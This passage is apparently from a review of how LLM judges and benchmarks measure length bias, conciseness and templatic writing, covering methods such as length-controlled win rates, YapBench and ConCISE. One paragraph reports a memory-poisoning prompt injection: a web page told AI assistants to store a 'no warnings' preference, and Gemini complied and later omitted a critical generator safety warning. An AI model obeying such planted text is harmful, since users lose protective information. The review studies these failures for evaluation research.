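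It starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a question x:

log-odds that m beats b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the question or length.
- **Length:** d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ shows how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The function tanh flattens out, so that an answer one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. Each further increase in length therefore matters less.
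- **Question difficulty:** γ_x reflects how hard the question is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b adjusts how much this matters for the tested model. A model may do relatively well on the very questions that the baseline finds hard.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each question from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. Arena's style adjustment instead uses one length coefficient for all models.

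Once they have the coefficients, they set the length term to zero, convert each question's remaining log-odds L to a probability using 1 / (1 + e^−L), and average the probabilities.

Suppose the model and difficulty terms for a question add up to 0.3, and the length term adds 0.5, as it would if φ were 0.66 and the answer were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's.

- Raw: 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a win rate of 69 percent.
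- Length-controlled: 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, which gives 57 percent.

The tested model still wins more often than not, but it has lost most of its lead. If its answer had been shorter by the same amount, the length term would have been −0.5 and the raw win rate 45 percent. The controlled rate would still be 57 percent, so the correction raises the win rates of concise models as well as lowering those of long-winded ones.

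The equation also keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50 percent, and swapping the two models turns a score of 57 percent into 43. Dividing a score by the length of the answer wouldn't guarantee either property.

### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. They asked several models for the most concise answers possible, then for the most detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers rose from 22.9 percent when concise to 64.3 percent when detailed, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

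The improvement varied more across other models. Mixtral's raw score ranged over 11 percentage points and its controlled score over less than one. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the range narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2, though its starting score was higher. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to each model's score, and it fell from about 25 percent to 10 percent across the models. Some of the remaining spread may be justified, because asking for detail can produce a more useful answer.

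The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to Arena's ranking of 38 models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Since Arena's voters also favour longer answers, the closer match suggests that the judge had overvalued length more than people do, but it doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality alone. Several open models dropped eight places, while the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20.

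A developer can also exploit a length correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones at full length. The regression can then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the controlled rate was 25.9 percent. They then penalised large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. This lowered the controlled rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate. Automatic benchmarks also have weaknesses other than length, and even a fixed answer unrelated to the question has scored highly on them.

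### When the extra length is useful

Like Arena's style adjustment, this correction can't separate useful detail from padding. In the worked example, suppose 0.4 of the 0.5 came from useful detail and 0.1 from padding. A fair win rate would then be 67 percent, but the correction would still give 57. Fitting φ separately for each model doesn't solve this. If a model writes longer answers on the questions where it has more to contribute, the regression will attribute some of that contribution to length.

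Simpler corrections have the same weakness. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark that scores answers against rubrics, deducts a fixed amount for each character over 2,000 and adds the same amount for each character under. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, applies the formula:

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

Here s is the original score, between 0 and 1. The model's answers averaged about 4,400 characters, so its score drops by about 7 points out of 100. The deduction per character is the same for a needed warning about a drug interaction as for a stock caveat, although the warning may earn rubric points that offset it.

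A fair deduction for length is hard to set. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates one by prompting models for answers of different lengths and fitting a line to the scores. But part of the slope may reflect correct findings that only the longer answers include. As a sensible safeguard, the benchmark gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short.

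Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to treating length as mere bias. They divide the quality a judge perceives into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer remains once the question is known.

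They tested the two parts by changing GPT-4's answers and having GPT-4 compare the changed versions with the originals. Answers pasted three times, which made them longer without adding information, lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly, so the judge didn't reward every extra word. Asking for comprehensive answers, with nothing else changed, raised both information mass and win rate. The benefit of longer answers also seemed to have a limit, since answers averaging 708 words had a raw win rate of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for those averaging 913 words.

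However, an answer can gain information mass without becoming more useful. In the bus example, the town's founding date is hard to predict from the question, so including it would add information mass, but the councillor would learn nothing about buses. Entropy can distinguish new material from repetition, but it doesn't measure whether the new material helps.

### Comparing answers of equal length

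Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca as an alternative to the regression. It changes the reference answer instead of the score. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval question, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each test answer with the reference in the same band, so neither has much of a length advantage.

Twenty-five people who worked on language models in research or industry helped check the results. The table shows the win rates, in percent, of three kinds of GPT-4 answer. "Enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

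| GPT-4's answers | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because the first and third columns of figures differ. For concise answers, people gave a win rate of 10.8 percent and the correction gave 35.2. But people's votes are also affected by length, which the correction is meant to exclude. A fairer comparison uses people's votes when the reference had a similar length. The gaps then shrink from 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 points to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5.

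People preferred the enhanced answers to references of similar length 58.9 percent of the time, but the correction put them at 49.4 percent, 9.5 points lower and no better than GPT-4's ordinary answers. We would expect this gap if the regression had treated useful detail as length bias. The matched comparison avoided that mistake and came within about one point of people's votes in all three cases.

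When a brief reply would do, matching answers by length hides excess length from model judges, as it does from human raters. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question is whether a tweet is offensive, and the test answer is more than 500 words long. People preferred the usual, much shorter reference to this answer, while GPT-4 preferred the long answer. When the reference was also more than 500 words long, people and GPT-4 agreed, although both answers were far too long for the question. Matched comparisons are better for judging which of two models gives more content in a given space, but unmatched ones are better for judging whether an answer needed that space.

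### How to audit a judge

Someone who relies on a model judge can test it directly by making altered copies of the same answer. Because the content is known, there is no need for human votes or a regression. The short bus answer suggested earlier for testing human raters (sentences 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8) can serve as the original. The judge compares it with three copies:

- **Padded:** add back the filler in sentences 1, 2, 6 and 10. The judge should call a tie or prefer the original.
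- **Shortened:** remove sentences 7 and 8. The judge should prefer the original, because the copy no longer contains the conclusions.
- **Reformatted:** turn the same five sentences into a bulleted list with the figures in bold. The judge should call a tie unless the list is clearly easier to use.

It is best to leave out sentence 9, the claim that residents will welcome the buses, because a judge might reject it for being unsupported, and the test would then no longer be about length.

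The audit needs padded copies of many answers of the kind the judge will assess. A model can write the padding, but a person should check it, because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers in Soumik's set were shorter than the originals.

The judge should compare each pair in both orders, with ties allowed. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, its verdict depends on order rather than length. The length bias is the share of pairs in which the padded copy wins both times, minus the share in which the original does. Suppose the padded copy wins both times in 40 of 100 pairs and the original in 10, while the other 50 are ties or change with the order. The bias is then 0.30, with a margin of error of about 0.13. With only 25 pairs, the margin would be about 0.25, and a bias of this size would be hard to establish.

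Judging each pair of answers in both orders is worthwhile, even though Soumik found almost no position bias. That test used identical answers and allowed ties, and its score lets preferences for first and second place cancel out. Zarei and colleagues instead forced judges to choose between different summaries of similar length and counted every reversal. Changing the order reversed the verdict in 24 percent of pairs in the best case and 53 percent in the worst. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the source article, so an audit of answers based on sources should put the sources before the answers in some runs and after them in others.

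Allowing ties doesn't by itself make a judge consistent. In Zarei and colleagues' tests of overall preference, it increased inconsistency in six of eight settings, mostly because judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Consistency improved when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on one criterion at a time. But the judge then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons, and called most of the rest ties. The shortened copies help catch a judge that calls everything a tie, because it will do well on the padded copies but fail on the shortened ones.

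The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gave five model judges several versions of the same instructions, which human reviewers had rated as largely equivalent. Repeated runs with one wording agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.89), but agreement across wordings averaged about 0.40, compared with 0.80 for people who received the reworded instructions. An audit should therefore use the exact instructions the judge will have in practice, then repeat the test with a second wording to see whether the bias persists.

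Existing data can help when it isn't practical to make copies. If experts have already marked the better answer in each pair, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests splitting the pairs by whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time when the longer answer is better and 60 percent when the shorter one is has a length bias of 0.30. If people have scored single answers instead, one can subtract their scores from the judge's and see whether the difference grows with length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in length bias that earlier checks of consistency and agreement had missed. This method measures only how much more biased the judge is than the human raters, so it won't detect a preference for padding that they share.

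If the judge fails on the reformatted copies, the simplest fix is to remove headings, lists and bold text from all answers before judging, as Soumik recommends. A failure on padding is harder to fix, and asking the judge for more reasoning may make it worse. The copies should go through the judge again after any change to the judge's model or instructions.

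## Measuring how much of an answer can be cut

Someone auditing a judge knows which text is padding because it was added on purpose, but the padding in an ordinary answer has to be measured. The easiest way is to compare the answer's length with that of a short reference answer. Having a model compress the answer takes more work, and removing one sentence at a time takes the most, because someone has to reread the text after every cut.

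### Comparison with a minimal sufficient answer

Borisov and colleagues wrote the minimal sufficient answers in YapBench, a benchmark that covers three kinds of request. When several short answers were possible, they used the most common one as the reference.

| Kind of request | Number | Example | Reference answer | Models with the most surplus here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or empty input | 60 | :):):) | Could you clarify your question? | 16 |
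| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell | 10 |
| One-line coding task | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | wc -l file.txt | 50 |

The score for one request, the YapScore, is the number of characters beyond the reference answer:

YapScore = max(0, length of response − length of reference answer)

If someone asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, the reference answer is "0", which is one character long. A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities scores 146. A model's YapIndex averages its median scores for the three kinds of request:

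YapIndex = (median for vague input + median for facts + median for code) / 3

Medians stop a few very long replies from dominating the result, and equal weights stop the larger categories from counting for more.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. The YapIndex ranged from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Coding tasks produced the most surplus text in 50 of the 76, often as headings, explanations and repeated code. The pattern was very different for some models, such as GPT-5, which added a median of 8.5 characters to factual answers but 272.5 to replies to vague input. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking what the person had in mind.

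Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation between release date and YapIndex was only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least wordy model, dates from 2023. GPT-5.2 scored 87, well below GPT-4o's 167, and GLM-4.7 was the fourth least wordy with 66, although GLM-4.5 was the wordiest. Differences this large between versions support Borisov and colleagues' view that wordiness depends on how developers train a model to respond rather than on its general ability. The tests date from around the end of 2025, so they don't cover later models.

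Total output has grown much faster than this weak trend suggests. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Those questions are mostly harder than YapBench's, so some of that growth may be useful work. YapBench also leaves out reasoning that the user doesn't see.

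The YapScore doesn't measure correctness, so a wrong one-word answer scores zero. It also requires a reference answer that people can agree on. The bus answer from the first section is about 790 characters long, and about 760 of them are surplus if "Yes, if it orders by 30 June" is enough for the councillor. The surplus drops to about 380 if the councillor also needs the figures and payback times in sentences 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

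Expert answers can serve as a rough reference for harder questions. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' answers averaged 536 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 2,320. Much of the extra text in the models' answers was section headers, undisputed points of law and background that the question didn't require. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, probably because the more capable models also wrote more. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words.

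### Compression without a reference answer

Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, do without a reference answer by having a model shorten the answer itself. The model produces a paraphrase of the main ideas, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy of the answer without its inessential words. A second prompt asks whether each version keeps the original meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score is the average share of the original length that remains:

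ConCISE = (paraphrase + selection + pruned copy) / (3 × original answer)

Lengths are counted in words. If three shortened versions of a 100-word answer have 40, 50 and 60 words, the answer scores 0.5. A higher score means a more concise answer. This is the most plausible reading of the published formula, whose definitions are inconsistent. The paper describes the terms as numbers of words removed, but then wordier answers would score higher, whereas the scores rose with people's ratings of conciseness. The formula also has no term for the meaning check, so a shortened version that fails it could still affect the score.

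To test ConCISE, the researchers took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each with the same facts. ConCISE scores matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more concise in 90 to 94 percent of comparisons, depending on which model did the shortening. When a model was asked to pick the more concise answer directly, its choices matched people's in 39 percent. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to make the padded versions notably longer, so a word count might have done as well as ConCISE, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

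Compression can also miss surplus facts. If a reply to the question about Australia's capital adds Canberra's population and founding date, a model can't shorten it much without losing a fact, so the reply looks concise. Borisov and colleagues similarly object that ConCISE measures an answer against itself and not against what the task requires. Ghafari and colleagues warn, conversely, that text that looks redundant may be necessary in financial disclosures and teaching material.

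A model's claim that a shortened answer keeps the original meaning is weak evidence, because model judges are bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared eight judge designs on clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from those with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content had been left out. Listing the facts in the original and looking for each one in the shortened version is safer.

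### The deletion test

The deletion test applies the definition of filler directly. An evaluator removes one sentence, rereads the rest, and asks whether the reader could still draw every conclusion the full answer supported. If so, the evaluator leaves the sentence out and goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the evaluator puts it back.

Whoever makes the cuts has to test each sentence against the text that remains after earlier cuts. Sentences 3 and 6 of the bus answer both give the price difference, so the councillor needs only one of them. Someone who tested each against the full answer would cut both and lose the price difference. When two sentences repeat each other, it makes sense to keep the clearer one, which here is sentence 3.

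| Sentence | What the councillor loses without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question is whether… | Nothing | Cut |
| 2. Many factors matter | Nothing | Cut |
| 3. $300,000 more to buy | The extra cost | Keep |
| 4. Saves $25,000 a year | The saving and the bus's lifespan | Keep |
| 5. Grant of $150,000 | The size of the grant | Keep |
| 6. The price again | Nothing, because sentence 3 gives it | Cut |
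| 7. Recovery in six years | The payback time with the grant | Keep |
| 8. Pays only if ordered by 30 June | The reason to order in time | Keep |
| 9. Residents will welcome the buses | A prediction about residents | Keep |
| 10. Weigh the options carefully | Nothing | Cut |

Four of the ten sentences are padding, and they take up a little over 40 percent of the text.

Sentence 7 should stay, even though it follows from sentences 3, 4 and 5, because the councillor may not think of doing the sum. The test therefore has to depend on what the intended reader would conclude, not on what someone could derive with enough effort.

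The deletion test finds padding but not missing inferences or unsupported claims. Sentences 3, 4 and 5 survive the test although they add nothing to the sources. An answer made up of these three would pass without a cut and still leave the councillor to do all the reasoning. Sentence 9 also survives, although no source supports it.

### Why automatic deletion goes wrong

Rereading ten sentences takes a few minutes, but doing it for thousands of answers is impractical. *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction* (2024) automated a similar test for the reasoning that models write before they answer. It removes sentences from the reasoning and measures whether the model still assigns the same probability to the correct answer. This shows whether the model's answer depends on a sentence, but a reader may need different sentences.

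In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the test for readers. Their program compares each sentence with the earlier ones as the model writes. If a sentence closely resembles any of them, a second model checks whether it follows from the two most similar ones. If it does, the program hides it from the reader.

The researchers ran this on 670 prompts with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The program hid just under 3 percent of the text. The researchers read 936 of the deletions and found that 59 percent had removed content or damaged the form of the answer. The automatic measures had all looked good, including one showing that the result kept more of the content than an answer cut off at the same length.

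In one list of names, the program deleted "It is a unisex name" under later entries because the same sentence had appeared under an earlier one. It also deleted "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" as a repetition of the question, although that sentence was the answer. Requiring greater certainty before each deletion didn't help, because identical sentences imply each other even when they are about different names. Results improved when the researchers counted a sentence in a list as redundant only if the same list item already contained its content, and added exceptions for verse, dialogue and other special cases. On new prompts, about 10 percent of deletions were still harmful.

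Literal repetition was also rare. In a separate set of prompts, a duplicate detector marked only 2 to 5 percent of sentences as restatements, although the share reached 12.5 percent when the models could write longer answers. The instruction "Be concise" shortened answers by 36 to 50 percent, mostly because the models covered less. When the researchers asked a model which of its own sentences were redundant, it did no better than chance. These are small, older models, and stronger ones may do better. In the bus answer, a search for repetition would find only sentence 6 and perhaps sentence 1. Sentences 2 and 10 repeat nothing, but an editor cuts them because they would fit almost any decision.

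### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

Extra words may also be a sign that an answer is wrong. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) studied what they call *verbosity compensation*, in which a model uses more words than it needs despite being asked to be concise. They tested 14 models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Claude 3 and 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families. Each question had a reference answer of at most three tokens, and they counted any longer response as verbose.

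Llama 3 70B gave verbose responses least often, in 14 percent of cases on average over five datasets, compared with 29 percent for GPT-4o. In verbose responses that were at least partly wrong, the researchers found five patterns: repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, being vague, adding detail and adding formatting. As an example of vagueness, one model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large.

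Average recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, was about 12 percentage points lower for verbose responses than for concise ones, even though recall should favour longer responses. But on one dataset, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose responses did better than its concise ones.

The researchers examined uncertainty in four models and found that it increased with response length. They suggest that when no informative first word is clearly the most probable, a model begins with something safe, such as words from the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence. Hard questions could still make responses both longer and less accurate, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show that extra words cause errors.

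Newer studies only partly agree. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Correct responses had a median length of 280 tokens, and wrong ones 256. When the models also received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 for correct responses and 668 for wrong ones. Length therefore didn't help identify errors, although this study didn't repeat the strict demand for brevity.

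*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), however, found that output length predicted errors well on a mathematics benchmark in all eight models it covers, with or without reasoning training. Length predicted errors less well on other kinds of task. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones on four benchmarks, but the lengths overlapped heavily.

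The relationship between trace length and accuracy also varies by model. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems was 93 percent for medium-length traces and 44 percent for the longest tenth. Length made little difference for QwQ and Qwen3, because their long traces were full of rechecking and rewording that neither raised nor lowered accuracy.

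Whether forcing a model to be brief makes it more accurate is a separate question. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, limited answers to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension. Large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points. However, Hakim ran this test on only 115 of the 1,485 problems, all ones on which large models had done worse than small ones. The large models had plenty of room to improve on those problems, and the gain may not carry over to the other 1,370. The limits also didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension, and asking for the final answer alone lowered accuracy.

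When a question calls for a short factual answer, it is reasonable to double-check a reply that doesn't answer directly or offers several possible answers, but length alone is a poor reason to distrust a long report.

### When short answers leave out too much

A model that has learned to avoid padding can also cut things the reader needs. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 questions about everyday decisions in areas such as health, money and safety. Each question has two or three critical items, which would change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional ones. Five models answered every question twice with only the relevant facts about the user in memory, and twice with the added line "Prefers short, simple answers". Two model judges checked the answers for each item, and an item counted as missing only if both judges agreed that it was.

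| Model | Answers missing a critical item, no preference | With the short-answer preference | With the preference and no hint of the gap | Change at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 59% | +10 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 22% | +4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 17% | +6 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% | +1 point |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 10% | −1 point |

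The last column comes from a broader analysis that also includes memories describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers. Across the five models, these memories and the short-answer preference raised the share of answers with a critical gap by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points among answers of the same length. Nearly four fifths of the increase was therefore associated with shorter answers. Only Gemini and DeepSeek showed a clear increase among answers of the same length.

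The models cut optional items more than critical ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 included 98 percent of critical items before the cut and 94 percent after, while its share of optional items fell from 58 percent to 41 percent.

Short answers don't have to leave out warnings. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain, Gemini's 23-word reply with the short-answer preference still said to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. Gemini gave a worse reply after summarising a web page that contained an instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. It saved this as the user's preference and later answered the generator question with "Under an eave or awning." After reading such a page, Gemini missed a critical item in 93 percent of answers and DeepSeek in 84 percent,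 while Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna were unaffected.

Cahyono did not show that the omissions lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 22 percent of its plans were harmful or uninformed with the short-answer preference and 20 percent without it. But a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge that a person may not be able to fill. Models also wrote and checked the scenarios, and no subject experts validated them.

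The most effective remedy was to have the model first list one to three essential points, without seeing the user's preferences, and then write a short answer around them. In a harder version of the test, the memory described an anxious user who wanted short answers, and the question itself asked the model to keep it simple. There, the remedy worked better for four of the five models than telling them never to omit important information and to mention any details they left out. That instruction mostly led models to admit that something was missing. The share of DeepSeek's answers with a critical gap fell from 47 percent to 31 percent with the instruction and to 19 percent with the list.

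Before a deletion test, an editor can likewise list the facts the answer must keep. For the bus question, the list would include the 30 June deadline, so "Yes, buy electric buses" would be too short, even if it scored well for brevity.

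## Detecting answers built from a template

A model that pads an answer about buses with all-purpose sentences like 2 and 10 probably uses them for other subjects too. Comparing its answers to different questions can show whether it does. Researchers have looked for templates in sentence grammar, in the order of moves and in the ideas themselves.

### Recurring sentence forms

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated grammatical patterns. Their software labels each word in a large collection of texts with its part of speech, such as article, adjective or noun. It then counts runs of four to eight consecutive labels and keeps the 100 most frequent, which are called *syntactic templates*. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow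 the same template, although the only word they share is "a".

The researchers had nine models summarise film reviews, news articles and medical evidence, and compared the results with summaries written by people. They counted how many texts contained at least one template of six labels. Because a longer text is more likely to contain one, they also counted templates per word.

| Summaries of | Models: texts with a template | People: texts with a template | Models: templates per 100 words | People: templates per 100 words |
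|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | 46% | 4.1–15.1 | 4.0 |
| News | 90% | 36% | 2.4–4.2 | 1.3 |
| Medical evidence | 88% | 83% | 1.1–5.2 | 4.9 |

For film reviews, Shaib and colleagues give a human figure of 38 percent, which averages the summaries in the table with the reviews themselves (29 percent). Length explains much of the gap between people and some models. GPT-4o, OLMo and Mistral used only slightly more templates per word than people did, while Llama 3 used nearly four times as many. On medical evidence, seven of the nine models used fewer than people did. The researchers attribute the high human rate on medical evidence to the genre, which is formulaic whoever writes it.

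A quicker check is to compress the sequence of labels with an ordinary file compressor, because repetitive sequences shrink more. The label sequences shrank by a factor of 6.1 to 6.9 for the models' film summaries and 5.3 for the human ones. Sampling settings meant to vary the wording made little difference, and 96 to 98 percent of OLMo's film summaries contained a template whatever the setting.

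These are older models, and newer ones may write differently. The method also needs hundreds of texts from the same source, so it can't assess a single answer. It doesn't account for meaning, and a sentence with a very common grammatical form may still contain the one fact the reader needs.

### The order of moves

People who describe a personal problem to a chatbot often get the same sequence in reply: sympathy, a summary of what they wrote, then suggestions. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, measured how common this is. They defined ten tactics and marked which phrases in each reply used which tactic, counting neighbouring phrases with the same tactic once. This turned each reply into a string of letters. Seven of the ten tactics appear in the template they found:

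- **P**, paraphrasing: restating what the person wrote
- **V**, validation: telling the person that their feelings are normal
- **X**, emotional expression: "I'm so sorry to hear that"
- **E**, empowerment: praise or encouragement
- **A**, advice
- **I**, information
- **R**, reappraisal: suggesting another way to see the situation

The other three are asking questions, offering personal help and describing one's own experience.

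The researchers wrote the template as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. It begins:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The reply may start with an emotional expression. Next comes any mixture of paraphrasing and validation, then perhaps one emotional expression or encouragement, and then any mixture of advice, information and paraphrasing.

A reply with the string PVPVAE has no X at the start, so the match begins with `[PV]+`, which matches PVPV. The next part is optional and matches nothing, and `[AIP]+` matches the A. The reply therefore matches the pattern, which covers five of its six letters, or 83 percent. The full template allows up to four more blocks, alternating between mixtures of V, X, E and R and mixtures of A, I and P. The first of these blocks matches the final E, so the full template covers the whole reply.

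Coverage across responses is the share of replies that match the template. Coverage within responses is the average share of a matching reply that the template accounts for. Gueorguieva and colleagues developed the template on replies that three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote to 101 Reddit posts. Because a template may fit the data it came from too well, they tested it again on replies to 1,000 posts. In this held-out sample, the model replies came from newer models in the same three families, and the human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. Another model did the coding.

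| Writers | Match the opening | Match the full template | Share of matching replies covered by the full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, first sample | 88–92% | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| Psychology graduates | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| Models, held-out sample | 62–88% | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |

The full template's extra blocks allow all seven tactics, so any reply that opens in the right way and uses only those tactics will match, whatever order the rest takes. The evidence for a fixed order therefore comes mainly from the opening. The psychology graduates' drop from 61 to 40 percent must come from replies that fit the opening but also include a question, an offer of help or a personal experience. On Reddit, 68 percent of the comments described the writer's own experience, which the models in the first sample never did. A chatbot has no such experience to describe,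 so this part of the difference isn't a sign of formulaic writing. The researchers also asked the psychology graduates to write as a close friend but the models to write as a peer supporter.

In the first sample, 500 people rated the empathy of replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. The three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20, and the psychology graduates averaged 3.71. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the graduates' replies averaged 234 words and the models' averaged between 147 and 234. But each person rated only four to eight replies, by a mix of writers, which is probably too few to notice a formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues also expect people to notice the pattern only after several conversations.

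### Comparing texts by the questions they answer

Coding tactics works for only one kind of reply, because someone has to define the tactics first. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general method, based on a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions. A language model divides each text into segments, removes names and other details, and, for each segment, writes one or two questions that it answers. The model then looks for sentences in a second text that answer the same questions.

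Suppose four sentences in the second text answer a question from segment A, and three of them are in segment B, so the score from A to B is 3/4. If the score from B to A is 1/2, the similarity between the segments is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.6. A *discourse template* is a run of consecutive segments in one text that match consecutive segments in the other.

In one test prompt, the head of NASA has to explain to a new president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In a second version, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. In both of Gemini's stories, an official briefs the leader on the secret, explains why the public must not know, and reflects on the burden of keeping order. Neither prompt required this sequence, and one person who answered the first prompt wrote a series of memories instead.

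In obituaries of different people, the models reused structures more than human writers did, and the models' structures were closer to each other than to those of the human writers. But the study had only ten human texts, some of them stories, and the human texts were on average nearly three times as long as the models'. A long text has more segments with no counterpart in a short one, which may explain some of the difference.

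The method is also hard to check. Namuduri and colleagues compared its matches with those of linguistics students, who often disagreed with each other about which sentences answered a question. The method had an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement with the students, compared with 0.29 for a standard measure of similar meaning.

### Similar ideas in different answers

Two answers can also make the same point in different words and a different order. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested for this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a self-help page's motto. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is near 1 for texts that say almost the same thing and near 0 for unrelated ones.

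When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models produced identical mottos.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic and vocabulary. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them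 scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, so some convergence remains. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline.

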